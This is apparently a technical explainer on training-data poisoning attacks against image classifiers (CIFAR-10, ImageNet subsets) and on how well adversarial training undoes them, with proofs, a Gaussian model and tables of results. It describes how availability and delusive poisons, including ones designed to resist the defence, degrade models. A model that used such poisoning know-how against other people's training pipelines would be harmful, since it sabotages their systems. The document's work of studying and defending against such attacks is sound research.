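Suppose the clean data are −0.6 and −0.2 with label −1, and 0.2 and 0.6 with label +1. The classifier outputs +1 for inputs above a threshold t and −1 otherwise. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.3 moves every point right by 0.3, so the poisoned data are −0.3 and 0.1 with label −1, and 0.5 and 0.9 with label +1. A learner that puts the threshold midway between the classes, as a support vector machine does, would set t to 0 on the clean data and 0.3 on the poisoned data.

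| Threshold | Ordinary risk on poisoned data | Adversarial risk on poisoned data, radius 0.3 | Clean risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The threshold 0.3 fits the poisoned data perfectly but misclassifies the clean point 0.2, so its clean risk is 1/4. Its adversarial risk on the poisoned data is higher, at 1/2. The ball around the poisoned point 0.1 runs from −0.2 to 0.4, and the ball around 0.5 runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Both balls cross the threshold, so both points count as errors. The balls around the two outer points do not cross it.

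No classifier can bring the adversarial risk below 1/4. The poisoned points 0.1 and 0.5 have different labels and overlapping ε-balls, so any label the classifier assigns in the overlap is wrong for one of them. Pydi and Jog observe that, in general, adversarial risk can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. Here the distance is 0.4 and 2ε is 0.6.

Thresholds between 0 and 0.2 and between 0.4 and 0.6 all reach the minimum adversarial risk of 1/4. At a threshold of 0.45, the clean risk is also 1/4, so the bound holds with equality. The adversarial error there comes from moving the poisoned point at 0.5 to the left, and its clean original does lie to the left, at 0.2. At a threshold of 0.15, the adversarial error comes from moving the poisoned point at 0.1 to the right, but its clean original lies to the left, at −0.2, so the bound allows for an error that does not occur on the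 clean data.

A defender who sees only the poisoned data has no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.15 to one of 0.45. The clean points could have been 0 and 0.4 with label −1, and 0.8 and 1.2 with label +1, and the attacker could have moved them all left by 0.3. The poisoned data would be the same, but 0.45 would classify every clean point correctly and 0.15 would get one wrong. With either threshold, the defender can be sure that the clean risk is at most 1/4. With a threshold of 0.3, the clean risk could be as high as 1/2, because the points now at 0.1 and 0.5 might originally have been at 0.4 and 0.2.

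Low adversarial risk on the poisoned data guarantees low clean risk, but a classifier with high adversarial risk may still do well on clean data. For example, the threshold −0.1 classifies the clean data perfectly, yet its adversarial risk on the poisoned data is 1/2, so a defender who minimises adversarial risk would reject it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Each poisoned input must keep the label of its original. Tao and colleagues also assume that every input within ε of x belongs to the same class as x. The inequality holds without this second assumption, but if the ε-balls around typical ships contained real trucks, every classifier would have high adversarial risk and the bound would be too high to be useful.

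The budget must limit every point. If even one image with nonzero probability moves further than ε, D̂ falls outside the ball and the theorem no longer applies as stated. The defender must also search a region around each poisoned point that contains every original it could have come from. Any distance works if both sides use the same one or the defender's ball contains the attacker's. The permitted changes also have to be symmetric. If an attacker could only brighten pixels, the originals would be darker than the poisoned copies, and a defender who searched only for brighter versions would miss them.

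The theorem treats the training data as an unordered distribution. Tao and colleagues justify this by noting that examples are usually shuffled during training. If the defender treats the data as a sequence, an attacker might exploit the dependence between successive examples, a case Tao and colleagues leave to future work. The inequality holds for any trained classifier that processes each input separately, whatever the order of its training examples. But that order can affect which classifier the training produces, and so how low its adversarial risk gets.

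The last assumption concerns how well the defender minimises. If f* has the lowest adversarial risk on D̂ of all the classifiers the defender can choose from, then

R(f*, D) ≤ min R_adv(f, D̂, ε) over all those f.

The attacker can influence this minimum by choosing D̂, but cannot raise it above the lowest adversarial risk on the clean data at radius 2ε. If the defender's training doesn't reach the minimum, the resulting classifier's adversarial risk on D̂ is still an upper bound on its clean risk.

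Computing that adversarial risk is harder, because it requires the true maximum over each ball. PGD may miss this maximum, so the adversarial loss a defender measures can underestimate the adversarial risk and even fall below the clean risk. In the four-point example, with a threshold of 0.45, a search that started at 0.5 and stopped at 0.46 would give an adversarial risk of 0, although the clean risk is 1/4. Tao and colleagues start each search in their experiments at a random point and take seven steps of length ε/5. Under the ℓ∞ norm, these steps can move a colour value by at most 1.4ε, but its permitted range is 2ε wide, so a search that starts near one end cannot reach the other. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect adversarial training to work, but the numbers computed during training do not prove that it has worked.

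The theorem applies to each loss separately, so a low adversarial cross-entropy guarantees a low clean cross-entropy. This also limits the clean error rate. When the network misclassifies an example, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2. The clean error rate is therefore at most the adversarial cross-entropy divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times the adversarial cross-entropy. But the classifier that minimises adversarial cross-entropy need not be the one that minimises the adversarial error rate.

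Frank studies this problem for two classes. Earlier work had shown that no convex loss is safe for all distributions. For some distributions, a sequence of models can approach the minimum adversarial loss while the adversarial error rate stays above its minimum. Frank proves that, for data with a probability density, typical convex losses are safe exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error rate is essentially unique. For two normal distributions with equal variance, that classifier is essentially unique when ε is less than half the distance between their means.

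Frank's theorem does not cover the four-point data because they have no density. They still show the same difficulty, since two separate ranges of thresholds tie for the lowest adversarial error rate. Suppose the defender fits a linear score wx + b by minimising the adversarial logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The loss is convex and the poisoned data are symmetric about 0.3, so the threshold at the exact minimum is 0.3. This threshold has an adversarial error rate of 1/2 and a clean error rate of 1/4, the same as for the support vector machine that ignored the attack.

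## Which features does the defence make a model use?

The bound holds for every classifier, so it does not identify the one that adversarial training produces. Tao and colleagues work that out in a model simple enough to solve exactly, with two classes of Gaussian data, one feature that predicts the label well and many that barely predict it. They adapted the model from one that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

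### Two classes, one strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ:

x ~ N(yμ, σ²I), with μ = (1, η, …, η).

The strong feature has mean 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Each of the d weak features has mean η or −η, where η is small. The examples below use σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the values that Tao and colleagues plot.

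The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε = 2η. Here that is 0.02, a fiftieth of the noise already in the feature. This is enough to reverse the relation between a weak feature and the label, but it barely affects the strong feature. Tao and colleagues consider two attacks, and both leave the strong feature alone:

- The reversing attack moves every weak feature against the label, so the poisoned mean is (1, −η, …, −η). It imitates the adversarial perturbation P1.
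- The strengthening attack moves every weak feature with the label, so the poisoned mean is (1, 3η, …, 3η). It imitates the hypocritical perturbation P2.

### Accuracy depends on an angle

A linear classifier with weights w outputs the sign of w·x. (It needs no constant term here, because the classes are symmetric and equally common.) On clean data, y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, and the classifier is right when this quantity is positive. Its clean accuracy is therefore

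Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖) ) = Φ( ‖μ‖ cos θ / σ ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and θ is the angle between w and μ. The best weights point along μ itself, and no nonlinear classifier does better on such data.

The strong feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy, and a single weak feature gives 50.4%. But 10,000 weak features together are as informative as the strong one. Using all the features then gives 92.1%. With 40,000 weak features, the best accuracy is 98.7%.

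Standard training on poisoned data finds the best classifier for the poisoned distribution, so its weights point along the poisoned mean. The damage depends on how far the attacker rotates that mean away from μ. Since all the weak features have equal means, the mean vectors lie in a plane whose horizontal axis is the strong feature and whose vertical axis combines the weak ones. If s = η√d, the true mean is at (1, s), the reversed mean at (1, −s) and the strengthened mean at (1, 3s).

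Tao and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that both attacks raise the clean risk of standard training, and that reversing raises it more. In the plane, μ makes an angle of arctan s with the horizontal axis. The reversed mean lies at the same angle below the axis, so it is 2 arctan s from μ. The strengthened mean is arctan 3s − arctan s from μ, which is more than zero. Because arctan flattens as its argument grows, arctan 3s is less than 3 arctan s, so the strengthened mean is less than 2 arctan s from μ. Accuracy falls as the angle from μ grows, which proves the theorem.

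With 10,000 weak features, the reversing attack turns the weights by exactly 90° and accuracy drops to 50.0%, the same as guessing. With 40,000, the angle is 127° and accuracy is 9.0%. The strengthening attack turns the weights by only 27° with 10,000 weak features, where accuracy is 89.7%, and by 17° with 40,000, where it is 98.4%.

The angle for the strengthening attack reaches its maximum of 30° when dη² = 1/3, so this attack lowers accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, whatever the values of d, η and σ. The corresponding image attacks lower a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 33 points. The model therefore ranks P1 and P2 correctly but greatly underestimates the effect of the strengthening attack. The budget of 2η may be part of the reason, since a larger one would turn the weights further.

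The formula also shows exactly how delusive attacks relate to adversarial examples. The reversed mean has the same length as the true one, so swapping them does not change the accuracy. A classifier trained on clean data and tested on inputs with reversed weak features would therefore also score 50.0% or 9.0%.

### What adversarial training does to the weights

An adversary who can change each feature by up to ρ lowers y(w·x) most by moving every feature against its weight. The score then drops by ρ Σ|wᵢ|, so on data with mean m the adversarial accuracy is

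Φ( (w·m − ρ Σ|wᵢ|) / (σ‖w‖) ).

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that the best linear weights come from soft-thresholding the means:

wᵢ = sign(mᵢ) · max(|mᵢ| − ρ, 0).

Each mean moves towards zero by ρ, and any mean smaller than ρ in absolute value becomes zero. This is best because feature i contributes wᵢmᵢ − ρ|wᵢ| to the numerator, which is at most |wᵢ| · max(|mᵢ| − ρ, 0). For weights of a given length, the sum of these limits is largest when the weights are proportional to the thresholded means, and with these weights the numerator equals that sum.

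If a poisoned feature has mean mᵢ and the attacker's budget is ε, the feature's true mean lies between mᵢ − ε and mᵢ + ε. Adversarial training with the same budget in effect uses the value in that range closest to zero, so it gives the feature no weight when the range includes both signs.

Tao and colleagues restricted the defender to linear classifiers because the nonlinear problem is hard under the ℓ∞ norm. This does not weaken the defender, because Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) prove in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance. Their adversary moves every input of a class by the same amount, towards the other class. This shrinks the means to their thresholded values, and no classifier can separate the two shifted classes better than the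 linear one with thresholded weights.

For equally common Gaussian classes, Dobriban and colleagues prove that any strictly decreasing loss, including the logistic loss, leads to the same weights as the 0–1 loss. The choice of loss did matter in the four-point example, where minimising the adversarial logistic loss led to the wrong threshold.

### Two different repairs

After the reversing attack, each weak mean is −η. This is smaller in magnitude than the budget of 2η, so adversarial training discards the weak features and uses only the strong one. The classifier's angle to μ falls from 2 arctan s to arctan s, and clean accuracy is 84.1% regardless of the number of weak features.

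The strengthening attack raises each weak feature's mean from η to 3η. Adversarial training subtracts 2η, which restores the true value, so the model still uses the weak features. It also subtracts 2η from the strong feature, which the attack did not change, so the weights are (1 − 2η, η, …, η). With η = 0.01, these weights point about half a degree away from the true direction, and the loss in accuracy is too small to show after rounding.

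| Training data | Training | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean accuracy, d = 10,000 (%) | Clean accuracy, d = 40,000 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | standard | 1 | η | 92.1 | 98.7 |
| Clean | adversarial | 1 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Reversed | standard | 1 | −η | 50.0 | 9.0 |
| Reversed | adversarial | 1 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Strengthened | standard | 1 | 3η | 89.7 | 98.4 |
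| Strengthened | adversarial | 1 − 2η | η | 92.1 | 98.7 |

Theorem 3 states that adversarial training has lower clean risk than standard training after either attack if η is below 1/3. For the reversing attack, this follows from the halved angle. For the strengthening attack, it follows from the ratio of a weak weight to the strong one, which is ideally η. Standard training gives 3η, and adversarial training gives η/(1 − 2η). The adversarial ratio is always above η, and it is below 3η exactly when 1 − 2η is above 1/3, which means η is below 1/3. The weights from adversarial training then lie between the true mean and the poisoned mean, so they are closer to the true mean than the poisoned mean is.

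At η = 1/3, the strengthened weak features have mean 1, the same as the strong feature. Both kinds of training then weight all features equally, so the defence has no benefit. If η were slightly larger, adversarial training would do worse than standard training, because subtracting the budget would weaken the strong feature proportionally more than the weak ones. The condition therefore requires the weak features to stay weaker than the strong one even after the attack.

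The same rule covers patterns that are unrelated to the label in clean data, like the random noise of P5. Suppose the weak features are noise with mean 0, and the attacker shifts each of them by 2η in the direction of the label. With 10,000 such features, a model trained the standard way relies on them, and its clean accuracy falls from 84.1% to 67.3%. As the number of features grows, its accuracy approaches 50%. Adversarial training subtracts this shift, so the model ignores the planted features and keeps its 84.1% accuracy.

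An attacker could also reverse some weak features, strengthen others, or move the strong feature too. With η = 0.01, none of these changes brings the accuracy of adversarial training below 84.1%, as long as the attacker only shifts the two class means by opposite amounts. The poisoned mean of a weak feature always lies between −η and 3η, so its weight after thresholding lies between 0 and η and never counts in the wrong direction. Keeping some weight on a weak feature does not make the classifier worse than one that uses only the strong feature.

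The general bound is nearly exact in this model. For d = 10,000, standard training on reversed data produces a classifier with a 7.9% error rate on that data. Its adversarial error rate there is 50.6%, just above its clean error rate of 50.0%. The adversarially trained classifier has an adversarial error rate of 16.4% on the reversed data and a clean error rate of 15.9%. The bound is this close because the worst change to a poisoned input is almost the same as undoing the attack.

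### The price on clean data

Even when nobody has poisoned the data, adversarial training discards the weak features, because each weak mean is η, still below the threshold of 2η. It scores 84.1%, compared with 92.1% for standard training. With 40,000 weak features, the gap grows from 8 points to nearly 15. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), starts from the same result, that adversarial training on clean data leaves only the strong feature.

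The defender cannot avoid this 8-point loss on clean data without knowing more about the data. Suppose the weak features in the training set have mean η. They may be clean, or their true mean may be −η and an attacker may have added 2η. A defender who uses them scores 92.1% if they are clean and 50.0% if they were attacked. A defender who drops them scores 84.1% either way. No linear classifier can guarantee more, because any overall reliance on the weak features helps in one case and hurts in the other.

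Tsipras and colleagues found a similar conflict with a different strong feature, which equals the label with probability p. They prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ is at most δp/(1 − p) accurate when an adversary can shift each test feature by up to 2η. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack, because it has to get the accuracy above 95% from weak features. This holds for any amount of training data and any training method.

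*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a class of models whose loss is linear in the features, where the trade-off is due entirely to the non-robust features. The Gaussian model also has no trade-off when d = 0.

There is some evidence of thresholding on real data. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also obtained a robust classifier without adversarial training by applying standard training to only the well-correlated pixels.

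### What the model leaves out

Nonlinear classifiers would not help on these Gaussians, but real images are not drawn from two Gaussians, and a deep network learns its own features during training. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust features. Standard gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training provably strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones. This agrees with the first repair, but the analysis covers adversarial examples at test time, not poisoned training data.

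The Gaussian model also lacks the preference for simple features that probably explains much of the damage these attacks do on image data. In the Gaussian model, standard training weights each feature by how informative it is in the poisoned data, and the strong feature always keeps its weight of 1.

Thresholding weak features one by one cannot fully explain the defence, because it does not explain why adversarial training with an ℓ2 ball recovers most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the adversary's budget limits Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the same classifier is optimal in this model for every budget too small to make the classes indistinguishable. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 ball would then find the same weights as standard training, so it would neither reduce accuracy on clean data nor recover accuracy lost to poisoning. The general bound would still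 hold, but standard training would already minimise it.

The figures so far assume that the defender knows the poisoned distribution exactly. In practice the defender has only a sample, and weak features are hard to measure. For a simple linear loss, Dobriban and colleagues show that adversarial training applies the same thresholding rule to the sample means. With 10,000 training examples, each sample mean is typically off by about 0.01, which is as large as η. After the reversing attack with d = 10,000, about one weak feature in six then crosses the threshold by chance and gets a small weight, nearly always with the wrong sign. Clean accuracy after adversarial training is about 81% instead of 84.1%. After the strengthening attack, the advantage over standard training almost vanishes, at 88.8% against 88.6%. The accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean data also shrinks, from 8 points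 to about 2.4, because standard training cannot make full use of weak features measured so poorly. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) derives the best possible rates for learning robust classifiers from samples in Gaussian models of this kind.

Both of Tao and colleagues' attacks spare the strong feature. In the variant they studied in 2022, the strengthening attack raises the strong and weak features by the same amount, and adversarial training with a matched budget then recovers the direction of the true mean exactly. This is ideal for clean accuracy, but the classifier again relies on the weak features and is as vulnerable to adversarial examples as one from standard training on clean data.

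## How much accuracy does adversarial training recover?

In the Gaussian model, adversarial training undoes most of the harm from both attacks. Tao and colleagues tested it on real networks by poisoning CIFAR-10 in six ways and adversarially training on the results with a matched budget. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even on unpoisoned data, so the appropriate baseline is adversarial training on clean images. A ResNet-18 reached 94.62% after standard training on clean images and 85.18% after adversarial training on the same images. Adversarial training on images poisoned with L2C gave 82.84%.

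### Choosing the baseline

Write A_std and A_adv for the clean accuracy after standard and adversarial training. The gap between a defended model and an ordinary one then splits into two parts:

A_std(D) − A_adv(D̂) = [A_std(D) − A_adv(D)] + [A_adv(D) − A_adv(D̂)].

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, whether or not the data are poisoned. The second is the accuracy still lost to poisoning despite the defence. For L2C, the total gap is 11.78 points, of which 9.44 come from adversarial training and 2.34 from poisoning. Without the defence, L2C lowers accuracy by 78.86 points, so adversarial training removes about 97% of the damage. If the defended model is instead compared with standard training, the figure is 85%.

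An unauthorised trainer who uses adversarial training to counter a poison still ends up with a less accurate model than clean data would have given, which gives the data owner some protection. But every poison strong enough to rule out standard training causes the same loss of accuracy, so the loss can't show that one poison resists adversarial training better than another.

### Six poisons on CIFAR-10

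Tao and colleagues perturbed every training image by up to 8/255 and gave the defender the same radius. They trained each ResNet-18 for 150 passes through the data, held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and measured accuracy on the 10,000 clean test images. The table gives this accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how far the accuracy of PGD training on each poison falls below the 85.18% it reaches on clean data. A negative number means the poisoned data gave the better model.

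| Training data | Standard | Random noise | PGD | GAIRAT | FAT | Surviving damage, PGD (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 81.90 | 87.43 | – |
| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | 79.96 | 85.51 | 2.34 |
| P1 | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | 79.61 | 86.05 | 1.00 |
| P2 | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | 82.68 | 88.98 | −1.56 |
| P3 | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | 82.05 | 84.39 | −1.19 |
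| P4 | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | 82.81 | 84.22 | 2.00 |
| P5 | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | 82.28 | 87.78 | 0.61 |

PGD training brings accuracy under each of the six poisons to between 82.84% and 86.74%, within 2.4 points of the clean baseline. The average remaining loss is about half a point.

Each 2021 result comes from a single run, and the results differ by about as much as chance would produce. When the same group later repeated adversarial training three times on each of several datasets, the standard deviation between runs was typically a little under one point. If the 2021 runs varied as much, the difference between any two would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and all six gaps are less than twice that. The 2021 results therefore show that adversarial training removes nearly all the damage, but not whether a particular poison still lowers accuracy by two points or has no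 remaining effect.

### Random noise as a control

The random-noise column tests a simpler explanation of the recovery, that any disturbance during training would hide the faint pattern and make the network rely on the picture again. Tao and colleagues trained networks on images with fresh uniform noise from the same ball, without searching for the worst point. This raised accuracy by no more than about two points on five of the six poisons. P1, for example, went from 15.70% to 17.32%. P5 improved more, from 10.12% to 27.56%, but remained 57 points below PGD training. Both methods use the same radius, so the difference must come from how they choose points inside the ball.

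A rough calculation for P5 shows why the choice matters. The attacker makes each class's pattern r by drawing 3,072 colour values uniformly between −ε and ε. A linear detector scores an image by its dot product with r, and adding the pattern raises that score by about 1,024ε². Random noise from the same range typically shifts the score by only 18ε², because its contributions mostly cancel, so the detector still works almost perfectly. An adversary who moves every colour value against the pattern lowers the score by about 1,536ε², which is more than the pattern added.

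The Gaussian model leads to the same conclusion. Equal random noise on every feature increases the variance but leaves the class means where the attacker put them, so the best weights still point in the poisoned direction. Adversarial training instead subtracts the budget from each mean. The proof of the bound also depends on the worst case, because the clean original is one particular point in the ball, and the loss there can be high even when the average loss over the ball is low.

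### Other versions of the defence

GAIRAT and FAT, two later versions of adversarial training, recover most of the lost accuracy, as expected of methods that also aim to lower adversarial risk. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that the search can easily push across the decision boundary, and FAT stops each search soon after it finds a misclassified point.

Tao and colleagues judged FAT the best overall. It has the highest accuracy on five of the six poisons, which matters to a defender choosing a method. But FAT also starts from a higher baseline, 87.43% on clean data, because its milder search reduces accuracy less. It falls below that baseline by 3.0 points on P3, 3.2 on P4, and 1.3 on average over the six poisons, while PGD and GAIRAT fall below theirs by an average of 0.5 and 0.3. With one run each, these differences may be chance, but they give no reason to think that FAT removes more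 of the poison's effect; its advantage is that it loses less accuracy on clean data.

### Larger photographs and a task without labels

Tao and colleagues also tried the six attacks on a two-class subset of ImageNet, with photographs of bulbuls (a kind of songbird) and jellyfish. The images were 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 32 × 32 in CIFAR-10, and the attacks and the defense both had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. Adversarial training raised accuracy under all six attacks. However, the dataset has only 100 test images, so at an accuracy of 90%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 3 points. The experiment therefore could not detect damage of the size that remained after adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

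Another experiment used rotation prediction, a form of self-supervised learning that needs no human labels. The trainer turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has the network predict the angle. To do this, the network has to learn something about the content of the images, and the trainer can then reuse its internal representation for another task. The attacker cannot falsify the labels, because the trainer generates them, but a delusive attack still works because the attacker can treat the four angles as classes and add perturbations that correlate with them.

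The attacks badly disrupted rotation prediction for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. To test the learned representations, Tao and colleagues froze them and fitted a logistic regression to clean, labelled images. The representations from poisoned data were poor, but adversarial training improved them under every attack. The improved representations were even slightly better than those from standard training on clean images.

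That last result does not mean that the defence more than repaired the damage. Tao and colleagues point to a hypothesis that adversarially trained networks generally transfer better to new tasks. If so, adversarial training on clean images would have produced even better representations, and some damage could remain unnoticed. The published plots for both the ImageNet and rotation experiments use standard training on clean data as the reference line. This comparison probably overstates the remaining damage for ImageNet and understates it for rotation prediction.

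### A second set of experiments, with three runs

In 2022, Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training on poisons from several research groups, again using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, with a radius of 8/255 for both the poison and the training. They reported means and standard deviations over three runs. The poisons included DeepConfuse (L2C), the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues, and the adversarial poisoning of Fowl and colleagues. Two others were the neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA), which crafts its noise on a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, and robust error-minimising noise (REM), which was designed to withstand adversarial training. The final poison was a new hypocritical perturbation, crafted on a slightly robust network.

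| Training data | Clean accuracy, standard training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Surviving damage (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 94.23 | 82.17 ± 0.71 | – |
| DeepConfuse | 17.22 | 81.25 ± 1.52 | 0.92 |
| Error-minimising noise | 22.72 | 83.67 ± 0.86 | −1.50 |
| NTGA | 11.15 | 82.99 ± 0.40 | −0.82 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 8.60 | 77.35 ± 0.43 | 4.82 |
| REM | – | 85.63 ± 1.05 | −3.46 |
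| Hypocritical perturbation | 75.92 | 88.07 ± 1.10 | −5.90 |

For DeepConfuse, error-minimising noise and NTGA, the differences from the clean baseline are small enough to be due to chance. For adversarial poisoning, the gap is 4.8 points, about ten times the standard error, so some damage clearly remains. Adversarial training still removes about 94% of the harm that this poison does to standard training. The defended model is 16.9 points worse than standard training on clean data, but 12.1 of those points come from adversarial training itself, which lowers accuracy even when the data is clean.

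The clean baseline here is 82.17%, three points below the 85.18% from 2021, although the network, dataset and budget are the same and only the details of training differ. A baseline is reliable only for results from the same training procedure. For example, the 83.67% accuracy for error-minimising noise looks like damage when compared with the 2021 baseline, but not when compared with the paper's own.

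With adversarial perturbations that Tao and colleagues crafted themselves, adversarial training also lost 4.0 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, and 6.5 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They found no measurable loss on Tiny-ImageNet, though the clean baseline varied by 2.6 points between runs. When they used perturbations crafted on a ResNet-18 to poison the training data for five other architectures, the loss ranged from 1.9 points for DenseNet-121 to 6.2 for MobileNetV2.

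The simple Gaussian model does not predict this loss, because it has only very weak features and one very strong one. Suppose instead that a feature has a mean m somewhat larger than the budget ε. On clean data, adversarial training gives it a weight of m − ε. If an attacker has already moved its mean to m − ε, adversarial training subtracts the budget again, and the weight falls to m − 2ε, or to zero if m is below 2ε. Real images probably have many features of this middling strength, which may explain why adversarial training does not recover the last few points of accuracy.

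The gains from hypocritical perturbations do fit the model. Strengthening the features offsets what adversarial training subtracts, so the defender recovers part of the accuracy that the defence loses. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, about halfway to the 94.23% reached by standard training. It also rose on the three other datasets and on all five other architectures. As the model also predicts, these networks were more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

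Tao and colleagues also tested whether adversarially perturbed images are worth keeping when some clean ones are available. Adversarial training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gave 63.90% accuracy, and adding the other nine tenths in perturbed form raised it to 77.71%. With 40% of the data clean, adding the perturbed remainder raised accuracy only from 77.11% to 78.54%. Earlier experiments found that perturbed images add little to clean ones under standard training. Adversarial training extracts useful information from them, which helps most when clean data are scarce.

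### Newer poisons

Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack crafts perturbations with a linear classifier, and they use the right baseline, adversarial training on clean data. At a radius of 8/255, adversarial training reached 79.25% accuracy with the poisoned data and 80.59% with clean data, so the attack lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 79 points under standard training.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a distribution. Their method estimates it from how close images of different classes are in a network's feature space, then changes each image by up to 8/255 to increase it. On CIFAR-10, standard training on the modified images gave 28.12% accuracy, and PGD-based adversarial training gave 74.5%. They describe the 74.5%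 as 21.5% lower than the accuracy from training on the original examples, and call the resulting model "largely unusable in practice".

The 21.5% seems to be a relative drop, like the other percentages in the paper. Accuracy on the original data was 95.12%, so the absolute gap is 20.6 points. Because the 95.12% comes from standard training, the gap includes any accuracy lost to the defence itself. Zhang and colleagues report no model adversarially trained on clean data, and they do not state the radius that the defence used. If it was 8/255, the baselines from the other experiments (80.6% to 85.2%) suggest that the poison still lowered accuracy by between 6 and 11 points. This would be a larger remaining loss than for any other poison with a matched baseline on CIFAR-10. But the estimate is rough because the borrowed baselines differ by nearly 5 points, and an unsuitable radius could account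 for part of the loss.

The lack of a common protocol makes it hard to compare poisons across papers, and Liu and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on criteria for unlearnability. In 2026, Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested eight poisons under one protocol, using a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave 83.41% accuracy on NTGA, 84.91% on DeepConfuse and 85.11% on adversarial poisoning, compared with a reported clean accuracy of "around 85%". It gave only 72.41% on error-minimising noise and 51.09% on REM. However, the defence used a radius of 4/255, half the usual attack budget, so these results do not test the case where the two match. In the 2022 experiments, where they did match, neither error-minimising noise nor REM did any harm. Hapuarachchi and Xiong recommend APBench, a shared set of implementations and tests for availability attacks, to make future comparisons more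 consistent.

Two other recent papers report poisons that remain much more effective under adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues say their attack on mutual information still does more harm than earlier ones. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents a method called FUSE and reports low accuracy, often close to guessing, under both data augmentation and adversarial training.

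The choice of baseline could not explain an accuracy near 10%, because adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 gives about 80%. Under the bound, a network that classifies 60% of the poisoned training images correctly at every point within the attacker's radius also classifies at least 60% of their clean originals correctly. A network that does no better than guessing on clean images has therefore almost certainly failed to reach low adversarial risk on the poisoned data, unless the defender's ball was too small to contain the originals. Measuring adversarial accuracy on the poisoned training set at the attacker's full radius would help distinguish these two cases.

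## What happens when the defender's budget or norm is wrong?

Matching the defence budget ρ to the attack budget ε requires knowing ε, but a real defender usually has to guess it. If ρ is larger than ε, the inequality R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂, ρ) still holds, but its right-hand side grows with ρ, so it becomes a looser bound on clean risk. If ρ is smaller than ε, the inequality can fail.

A single point shows what happens when the defender's budget ρ is too small or too large. Suppose a clean input at 0 has the label +1, an attacker with ε = 1 moves it to 1, and a classifier outputs +1 above some threshold and −1 below it. A defender with ρ = 0.5 checks inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. A classifier with its threshold at 0.2 gets all of these right, so its adversarial risk is 0, but it misclassifies the clean input, so its clean risk is 1. A defender with ρ = 2 checks inputs from −1 to 3. A classifier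 with its threshold at −0.5 then has an adversarial risk of 1, although it classifies the clean input correctly.

The failure is more gradual if the loss changes slowly. When the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance,

R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂, ρ) + L(ε − ρ),

because the clean input lies at most ε − ρ outside the defender's ball. For a deep network L can be so large that the extra term makes the bound useless.

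### Smaller radii often give better accuracy

Tao and colleagues held the attack budget at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and varied the defence radius for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best radius was about 0.4 for the class-wide perturbations P3 and P4, and about 0.25 for the per-image perturbations P1 and P2. A radius of only 0.1 removed much of the damage from the random patterns of P5. These values are approximate because they come from single runs.

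Liu and colleagues tested several poisons with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, including their own (PIL), which they make with a linear classifier. Self-ensemble protection (SEP) makes its noise using several checkpoints from one training run. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent after adversarial training at four radii.

| Training data | ρ = 2/255 | ρ = 4/255 | ρ = 8/255 | ρ = 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
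| Clean | 88.31 | 86.41 | 80.59 | 60.15 |
| PIL | 78.15 | 83.36 | 79.25 | 58.23 |
| Error-minimising noise | 87.04 | 85.91 | 80.21 | 62.53 |
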